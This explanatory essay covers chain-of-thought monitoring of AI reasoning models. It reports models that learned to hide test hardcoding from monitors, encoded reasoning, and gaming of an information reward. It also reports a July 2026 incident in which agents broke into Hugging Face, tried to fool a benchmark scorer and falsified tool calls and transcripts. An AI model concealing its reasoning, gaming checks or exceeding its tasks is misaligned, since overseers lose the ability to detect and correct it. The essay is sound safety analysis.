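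Suppose a coding model hardcodes the expected outputs and says so in 90% of its attempts, makes an honest repair in 9%, and hardcodes without saying so in 1%. Hardcoding passes the tests 95% of the time and honest repairs 35%. The developer subtracts one point whenever the model admits to hardcoding in its trace. The average rewards become −0.05 for open hardcoding, 0.35 for honest repair and 0.95 for silent hardcoding. Under the exponential rule from the earlier two-style example, the shares change as follows.

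| Updates | Open hardcoding | Honest repair | Silent hardcoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 2% | 97% |

Under the penalty, honest repairs become more common at first, but then the model mostly hardcodes without saying so in its trace. Without the penalty, it would also end up hardcoding almost every time, but it would disclose this in 99% of its traces, and the developer could see that the tests needed fixing.

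In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for passing two visible tests on short Python tasks and for convincing a monitor that it wasn't cheating. They saw a similar reversal, with cheating declining for about 400 steps and then returning once the model had learned to write traces that fooled the monitor.

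They also found that leaving traces unscored does not always prevent concealment. In one task, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem. In another, models translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the checker tested only the syntax. Models rewarded only for the task wrote traces that read like real solutions, then gave outputs that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the concealment worse, but it already occurred when the reward ignored the trace, much as in Yan and Hewitt's experiments with faulty rewards.

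### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning traces in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the traces reached preference models, learned scorers whose scores could depend on the traces' wording. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

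*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that the error went unnoticed for a long time and lists two other cases. In one, a separate fault let scorers see the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, which involved the older Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion within Anthropic about whether to keep traces from scorers at all.

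Redwood Research thinks quick checks would have caught the largest error, such as reading exactly what the scorer received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller Opus 4.6 error. For rare errors, a developer can change only the reasoning trace in many stored episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the largest error should have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

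Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, performance did not suffer, so the model was not relying on a private meaning of the words. However, this test can't detect reasoning that the model never wrote down. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate with long traces rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so this rise can't be attributed to the error.

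Grading a model's reasoning can also affect later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and this chain goes back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. This supports the earlier suspicion that some of the polite English in Claude's traces is inherited from those models.

### OpenAI's scan of its past runs

When Redwood criticised Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning traces away from its graders. OpenAI then built a system to detect graded traces automatically and found some in past training runs. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

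Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's tests of whether the accidental grading did damage. OpenAI found that graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that could not about as often as two graders without the trace, given slightly different prompts, agreed with each other. Its monitorability score, from the evaluations described earlier, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In several other experiments it graded traces on purpose, and various properties of the traces did not change. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

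OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

The remaining concern is that training could have removed rare remarks without changing anything OpenAI measured. For example, a model might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader might mark it down only there. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so comparing them would miss an effect of 0.1% or even 1%. Redwood Research put the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks, or something similarly concerning, at perhaps 3%.

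In this scenario the graded remarks would be a tiny part of training. Redwood gives the proportion as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but 1.5% of 0.1% is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times smaller. The corrected figure weakens the argument, but if the whole run used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the remarks would still have appeared in attempts totalling about 150 million tokens. OpenAI treats the real scale as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't compare it with the amount of training that damaged traces in published experiments.

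A model that no longer made such remarks would probably still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, because its trace would otherwise work as before. But investigators would find it harder to learn whether the model has bad aims before it acts on them. Redwood also notes that OpenAI's account is convincing only to readers who trust the company to report its evidence fairly, although OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after seeing a draft of the review.

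### Reasoning mixed with messages

Better software can stop a scorer from receiving the trace by mistake, but developers still have to decide what counts as the trace when a model alternates between thinking and acting.

An agent fixing a billing program might reason privately, query a database, tell a second agent that the failing tests are out of date and can be skipped, reason again, and tell the customer that the program works. The developer has to supervise both messages, since the second agent will act on one and the customer will rely on the other. But the note about the tests is also reasoning that would be useful to a monitor. If the scorer penalises it, the agent may learn to stop skipping tests or to send vaguer notes.

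*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs also changes the traces that lead to them, so the private text is affected too. Redwood's proposed check would not catch this, because changing the trace alone would leave the reward the same. A developer could apply each message's score only to that message's tokens, but habits could still carry over from the messages to the trace.

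Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses this matters more for Claude than the accidents did. He thinks Claude's traces reveal considerably less of its reasoning than OpenAI models' traces do, largely because Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its thinking and its output, and sometimes thinks in the output, where training does apply pressure.

### A reward for informative traces

Since training is likely to shape the reasoning trace anyway, some researchers want to choose how it does so. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward and the joint rewards of Yu and colleagues were early attempts. Anwar and colleagues' mutual-information reward is more general because it doesn't need a list of forbidden thoughts or a monitor's verdict.

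Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, $I(y;z\mid x)$ is how much reading the trace $z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $y$ for someone who already knows the prompt $x$. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a task, and the prompt gives no clue which half. A reader who sees only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether the model will cheat. Reading the trace removes the whole bit if traces always show whether the model cheats, and none of it if they look the same either way.

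To turn this into a reward, the method uses the group of attempts that GRPO already samples for each question. It asks how probable each output is after its own trace, compared with its average probability after all $n$ traces in the group:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.275, and the bracket is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four traces give the output a probability of 0.8, the bracket is zero, because the output is no more likely after its own trace than after the others. The bracket cannot exceed $\ln n$, which is about 1.39 for four attempts. Dividing by the output's length, $|y_i|$, removes an incentive to write long outputs.

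A high score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can see the property it cares about. If $m$ is that property, such as whether the code cheats, and depends only on the prompt and output, then

$$I(y;z\mid x)=I(m;z\mid x)+I(y;z\mid m,x).$$

The first term on the right measures how much the trace reveals about cheating, and the second measures how much it reveals about everything else in the output. A trace that discusses only variable names could score well through the second term alone. The method therefore depends on the hope that traces that reveal more about the output in general also reveal more about misbehaviour.

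When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to the task and monitor rewards, it largely worked as hoped. The model unlearned cheating on the Python tasks and never learned to cheat on the mathematics tasks. On the Lean tasks it cheated less but did not stop. The traces also became more complete. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model scored coverage on the Python tasks at 0.81 with the task reward alone, 1.67 with the monitor reward added, and 2.60 with the information reward as well.

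Coverage scores can be misleading, because a convincing false derivation can look complete to a judge. On the mathematics tasks, traces trained to fool the monitor scored 3.27 for coverage, almost as high as the 3.33 for traces trained with the information reward.

### Repairing damaged traces

In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turned the reward into a separate stage of training with no task reward or monitor. This version caps the reward of the most informative quarter of traces in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest. It also limits how far the model may change the output that follows a given trace:

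$$\max_{\theta}\;R_{\mathrm{MI}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,z)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

$R_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is the overall information reward, and $D_{\chi^2}$ is a divergence that is zero when the new model and the reference model respond to a trace in the same way. The limit discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. For example, if "check the parser" used to lead to a real check, the limit discourages the model from turning it into a code for hardcoding. The model can still change which traces it writes.

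The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces other training had damaged. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to give correct answers in fewer words. This partly provides the comparison missing from earlier research on length penalties. After 200 steps, a monitorability score combining coverage and legibility had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions, although accuracy had fallen too. The information stage recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. These percentages are uncertain, because in a separate comparison in the same paper the repaired model scores 3.47 on the science questions, slightly below the 3.48 reported for the damaged one.

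The second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to cheat on Python tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. The last column below shows OpenAI's g-mean² score, calculated from the average rates. Random flagging could score 0.25.

| Model | Cheating | Correct code | Cheating flagged | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
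| Information reward, no limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| Information reward with limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version with the limit is more useful, because it writes far more correct code and sets off few false alarms. But its monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

Surprisingly, a reward that never checks the code led the model to write correct code more often. To find out why, the researchers gave the repaired model's traces to the original cheating model and had it write the programs. It solved 47.6% of the tasks, almost the same as the repaired model's 48.2%. The cheating model could already turn an honest trace into a correct program but seldom wrote such a trace. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model replacing cheating with honest attempts, though it also disclosed somewhat more of the cheating that remained.

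The third model, another GPT-OSS-120B, answered customers' questions for a fictional company. It had learned from documents about the company and its monitoring to deny known product defects and to obscure its reasons. The repair reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining ones, up from 39.5% before the repair. The monitor's detection rate also rose on scenarios where the model lied both before and after the repair. Without the limit, the model stopped denying defects in this test, so the limit can also preserve bad behaviour.

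### Ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models without such damage, which leave less obvious room for improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of harmful requests, then had two monitors predict from partial traces whether the response would be unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's success rates on safe and unsafe cases, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. Unsafe responses became less common on two of the sets and slightly more common on the third, so the gain didn't depend on the model behaving better.

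There is weaker evidence that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. On the science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, and the average trace also grew from 71 sentences to 115, giving it more chances to contain such a passage.

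A reward that teaches models to write informative traces could also teach them to control what they reveal. Anwar and colleagues tested for this with CoT-Control. Adjusted for trace length, the compressed model's rate of following instructions about its trace was 6.1% before repair and between 6.0% and 7.0% afterwards, depending on the limit. The earlier training to write less had a larger effect, as the original model scored only 3.2%.

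### Can a model game the information reward?

The simplest trick is to copy the answer into the trace, which makes the answer very predictable. This works only when the attempts in a group give different answers. If every attempt answers 12, then 12 is just as predictable after the other traces, and copying it earns no reward.

To see whether a model would try it anyway, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the reward. They used a judge model to check for deliberate attempts at gaming.

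| Prompt during training | Traces with at least two copies of the answer | Deliberate gaming, according to the judge | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.051 |
| Says the evaluator rewards predictable answers | 55.1% | 0.9% | 0.064 |
| Explains the formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 1.1% | 0.058 |

In one trace, the model wrote of an answer, "That yields high MI." The researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward to any meaningful degree. That is a generous reading, because a single hint in the prompt led the model to repeat its answer in more than half of its traces, and the estimated information was about a quarter higher. Such copies wouldn't mislead a monitor, but they would raise the score without giving the monitor any information it couldn't get from the output.

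A private code would be worse, because the formula uses the model's own probabilities, so a trace that only the model understands can score as well as plain English. Anwar and colleagues tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its traces and still solved almost 60% of the equations. With the reward, the model stopped fooling the monitor and reasoned openly in one of five runs. In three others, it still fooled the monitor to some extent, partly by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the last run, it developed heavily encoded reasoning and had by far the highest information score, but it failed at the task.

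That failure suggests that small models are bad at inventing codes, but it offers little reassurance about larger ones. A more robust reward might use another model's probabilities, so that a trace would get no reward unless the other model could follow it, but the researchers expect this to be harder to estimate and train. The limit in the October version helps by discouraging new meanings. But it compares the model with its own earlier version, so it would preserve any private meanings that version already had. For example, if o3's odd vocabulary really did carry special meanings, this limit would tend to preserve them.

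The reward also gives a model no reason to mention something that doesn't affect its output. A model might suspect that it is being tested, or want something its developer would object to, and still write the same program. Mentioning either would add no information about the program, so it would earn no reward. Redwood feared that accidental grading might have removed remarks like these, and a developer who had lost them couldn't count on this reward to bring them back.

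## What a reasoning trace can support as a safety signal

A trace with no sign of misconduct may come from a model that behaved well, or from one that misbehaved without writing about it. The more often misconduct would leave a sign in the trace, the more a trace without one should reassure a reader.

### Finding something and finding nothing

If a coding agent writes that it will hardcode the expected outputs and then does so, a reader can confirm this by opening the program. A trace that shows no sign of misbehavior can't be checked this way, so its value as a safety signal depends on how well the monitor has performed on other runs.

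Let $b$ be the share of runs in which the model misbehaves, and $d$ the share of those bad runs that a monitor catches by reading the trace. If the monitor never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a run with a clean trace is bad:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d)+(1-b)}.$$

With 1% of runs bad, the results are:

| Bad runs disclosed | Risk left after a clean trace | Bad runs missed in 100,000 runs |
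|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30% | 0.70% | 700 |
| None | 1% | 1,000 |

A clean trace cuts the risk tenfold when the disclosure rate is 90%, but by less than a third when it is 30%. At 18%, the share that Yan and Hewitt's monitor caught among models trained on faulty rewards, the remaining risk would be about 0.8%, so reading the trace would hardly help.

When disclosure is poor, a flagged trace keeps much more of its value as evidence than an unflagged one. Suppose 1% of runs are bad, and the monitor flags every bad run whose trace discloses the misbehavior, along with 1% of honest runs. A flagged run then has a 48% chance of being bad if 90% of bad runs disclose, and a 23% chance if 30% do. Even 23% is far enough above the 1% base rate to justify checking what the model did. The check is necessary because a model may mention a cheat only to reject it.

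Low disclosure also matters less when a model misbehaves often. If each bad run has an independent 30% chance of being disclosed in its trace, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten bad runs will be. But the runs may not be independent. If a model has learned a habit that it never writes down, reading more of its traces won't reveal it.

### Why a measured disclosure rate goes out of date

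Developers can estimate $d$ with planted hints or deliberately faulty rewards, but the estimate applies only to the model they tested. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper on OpenAI's 13 evaluations, warns that new training procedures, new data or continued scaling could make a model harder to monitor.

A developer can't detect such a change from the number of flags. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. After more training, it catches only 30. The model may now misbehave in only 33 runs and disclose as much as before, so that about three bad runs escape notice. Or it may misbehave as often as before but disclose it only 30% of the time, so that 70 escape. Flags drop by the same amount in both cases, so a developer could mistake a loss of disclosure for better behaviour.

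Discarding models because of their traces can also leave a developer with models that disclose less of their misbehavior, even if no scorer reads the traces during training. Suppose that, in a large set of candidate models, 80% behave well, 10% misbehave openly in their traces and 10% misbehave silently. Discarding every model with incriminating traces reduces the share of bad models from 20% to 11%. This helps, but all the remaining bad models are silent, so another clean trace from a remaining model adds no information. Something similar can happen to a single model if its developer fixes each fault that the traces reveal and then trains it again.

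After each substantial stage of training, developers need to measure again how often the trace discloses misconduct, using cases they can identify without the trace. Even a new measurement may not apply to kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to test.

### Catching misconduct in training

During training, developers read traces mainly to find faulty rewards and broken tasks. They can sample many attempts at the same task, and a single line that openly describes a loophole may expose a fault that affects every attempt. It does little harm if some traces are unreadable, because others may be clearer.

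Omissions do the most damage to a reasoning trace's value as a safety signal, especially if the model leaves out the same thing every time. Pachocki acknowledges that leaving the reasoning unsupervised doesn't make a model write down tendencies it can act on without the trace. Developers can still hope to monitor the extra capability that comes from written reasoning.

### Watching agents at work

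A monitor watching an agent at work has less time, because it has to recognise a harmful action during the current run, perhaps before the agent finishes it. It can't wait for another run in which the reasoning trace reveals more.

OpenAI's monitoring system uses a model's reasoning as one of several kinds of evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers read the network's activations at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. The responsible teams then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds an estimated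 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

A model's greater control over its trace is the most dangerous change for monitoring, because the model may know that a monitor is reading it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors that had access only to its traces, partly by writing disproportionately short traces when it misbehaved. OpenAI staff say that monitors with access to both traces and actions still worked reliably.

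An agent's actions don't always show whether it misbehaved. Deleting a database leaves evidence regardless of what the agent writes, but an agent that deliberately fails a test may produce the same output as one that couldn't pass it. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance.

### Investigating the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, working under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, where they had access to about 1,300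 transcripts with unedited reasoning traces.

The traces helped the investigators establish what the agents knew and why they acted. Agents recognised that the activity was outside their assigned tasks but joined in to help other agents find a way to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer. One agent refused, and the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage in which it reasoned that the activity was malicious.

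At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in the cases METR saw, the traces also showed that they wanted to trick the automatic scorer rather than people. They planned to falsify the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read their reasoning too. One agent seemed unsure whether its reasoning was recorded, writing, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

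METR's investigators weren't sure why the agents ignored the risk that a scorer would read their traces. OpenAI tries not to score traces, so reinforcement learning may have taught the agents not to worry about this. The agents may also have picked up the idea from the benchmark's published description. If training was responsible, leaving the traces unscored had the benefit its supporters hope for.

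In one respect, the traces were more accurate than the record of actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, mostly as small experiments. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent then wrote excitedly in its trace that the trick had worked. The record of actions also showed the agents' preparations, so the traces weren't the only clue. METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification that the investigators had missed.

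Reading the traces was difficult even with privileged access. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, but one overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The Sol agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One, for instance, did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with an innocent description. Some instances of Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

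Other outsiders have much less evidence. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from traces. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. A commenter on the forum version objected to these terms and called for the same access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. METR says that OpenAI removed no other information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

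Of the changes that training can cause, strange wording probably hinders this kind of investigation most. If an agent omits its motive from its trace, investigators may find it in the agent's messages or in another agent's trace, but a private vocabulary could obscure all the messages and traces at once. The investigators already found short excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context, and METR's paraphrases include marked phrases whose meaning they couldn't determine. Reasoning that stayed in the activations would be even worse, and Greenblatt has said it would have greatly undermined the investigation.

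Even a clear trace doesn't explain how a model acquired its behaviour, a question OpenAI and METR left out of the investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends a fuller inquiry that would also try to link the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs. That would require training records and experiments as well as the agents' own accounts.

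### Traces in a safety case

Developers may also want to cite clean traces as evidence that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

A safety case based on traces might claim that serious misconduct requires long reasoning, that long reasoning must appear in the trace, that monitors would notice it, and that they found none. Because this argument relies on monitors finding nothing, it is weaker if the trace leaves reasoning out. It is weakest when the model no longer needs its trace for dangerous tasks, because serious misconduct then doesn't require long written reasoning, even if everything in the trace is honest. Astra's no-trace results make this a practical concern.

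OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

The proposal sets several requirements for monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists these:

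- Live monitors should have high recall, meaning that they catch a large share of misaligned actions.
- Urgent alerts should reach a person on call and be able to pause the run automatically.
- Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.
- Developers should keep transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, such as write-once storage.

A monitor with high recall can still raise many false alerts. Suppose it catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 runs with 1% bad, it raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so only about one alert in six is real. A developer that pauses training for every alert will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. Someone also has to measure the recall. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on a Chinese financial news site, the requirement is to catch *known* types of misalignment, which leaves open how well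 the monitor would do on unfamiliar ones.

Keeping traces away from graders helps preserve disclosure, though training on outputs can still change the traces indirectly. Write-once storage prevents later edits, but it wouldn't have stopped the falsified tool calls in the July incident because it would have stored the false output unchanged.

卜 also describes a process for challenging the safety case. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. If a new problem could invalidate the argument, the developer must be ready to pause the affected training. A sharp drop in measured disclosure should count as such a problem, because an argument that was sound at the start of a run may fail before the end.

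### How much weight to give the trace

One argument for continuing to rely on traces is that they have already been useful. OpenAI found that monitoring them can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and in the July investigation they provided evidence of motive that would have been hard to get elsewhere. People can also understand a trace without special training, while interpreting measurements of activations takes an expert. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has called traces the best current tool for safety and interpretability.

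Pachocki says that reasoning traces remain critical for studying Astra-class models, though OpenAI's ability to rely on them is diminishing. He describes trace monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work in unfamiliar situations. He hopes that better training can make traces easier to monitor and that developers can combine them with monitors that read activations. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

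Under its current policy, OpenAI uses traces as one of several sources of evidence. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of both reasoning and actions, and describes layers of protection meant to cover for one another's failures. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access.

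The benefit of combining monitors depends on whether they miss the same runs. Suppose a trace monitor catches 30% of bad runs and an action monitor catches 80%. If their failures are independent, only 14% of bad runs escape both, and if 1% of all runs are bad, a run that passes both monitors has about a 0.14% chance of being bad. But if the trace monitor also misses every bad run that the action monitor misses, 20% escape and the chance is about 0.2%, the same as with the action monitor alone. Developers need to test the monitors together, because both cases produce the same separate scores. Activation monitors need the same testing, against misconduct confirmed by other means.

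Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argues that the readability of traces was always too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and he opposes making it a principle that traces must stay readable. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that researchers can measure how much traces can be trusted, and that developers shouldn't break a tool before a replacement exists just because it will eventually fail. Achiam's warning is strongest against plans that assume traces will remain readable indefinitely, but it doesn't give developers a reason to ignore an incriminating trace today.

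A more radical view is that traces shouldn't count as reasoning at all. On this view, a trace is text that helps a model produce its answer, and rewarding only the final answer doesn't require that text to describe how the model reached it. The experiments with scrambled traces are one reason to be cautious about treating traces as reasoning. Another is that people tend to see thought in first-person text.

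However, a trace can be useful to a monitor even if it is unclear whether the text is reasoning, as long as the text is reliably correlated with the behaviour. If "I'll hardcode the outputs" usually precedes hardcoding, the line helps predict it even if the decision happened earlier in the network. The radical view has more force against clean traces. Someone who treats the trace as the model's complete thoughts may take a clean one as proof that the model behaved well, without checking how often misbehaviour leaves no sign in the trace.

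### Shared limits

If monitoring gets harder as models improve, a company that slows down to fix it may lose ground to competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, suggests using perplexity and other measurements to set a capability level that nobody should pass until monitoring reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to trace monitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

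Perplexity would make an awkward boundary. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, and weaker alignment auditing, at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began answering long-standing mathematics questions scored 0.76. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 reduces uncertainty from the equivalent of 2.14 equally likely tokens to 1.99, and a small difference in measurement could hide a change that size. For example, if one company's software divides the same text into 10% more tokens, its model could score 0.69 where another scores 0.76, even if it predicts the whole text no better.

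PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a similar objection from Microsoft's AI chief, who says different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges the problem but thinks greater openness could lead to a common method. thezvi also objects that perplexity covers only pretraining, but still considers it useful. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently.

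The focus on pretraining leaves a serious gap if the purpose is to protect traces. A developer could stay below the perplexity limit while running much more reinforcement learning, and so change what its models write without triggering any new requirement. OpenAI's proposal allows other measurements alongside perplexity. Controllability and disclosure would be sensible additions, since both can change without further pretraining.

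A monitorability requirement would need a common test as well. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its own evaluations, except those that use private or restricted data, so that other developers can report their results. But Goodhart's law would apply to any published test that determines whether a developer may continue. The developer could train a model to mention planted hints in its traces without making the traces reveal more about anything else. It would be safer if outside evaluators kept some tests private and reported the lowest scores as well as the average. They should also report scores for traces and actions separately, because a combined score could stay high if obvious sabotage was still detected, even after the traces stopped revealing deliberate underperformance.

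InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify the perplexity scores OpenAI published because the scores come from its internal code. OpenAI also hasn't said how anyone would enforce its proposed limits or what role governments would play. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the plan a "high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI commits to accepting no further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. It could keep this commitment without waiting for its competitors, but the card doesn't give a number for the limit.
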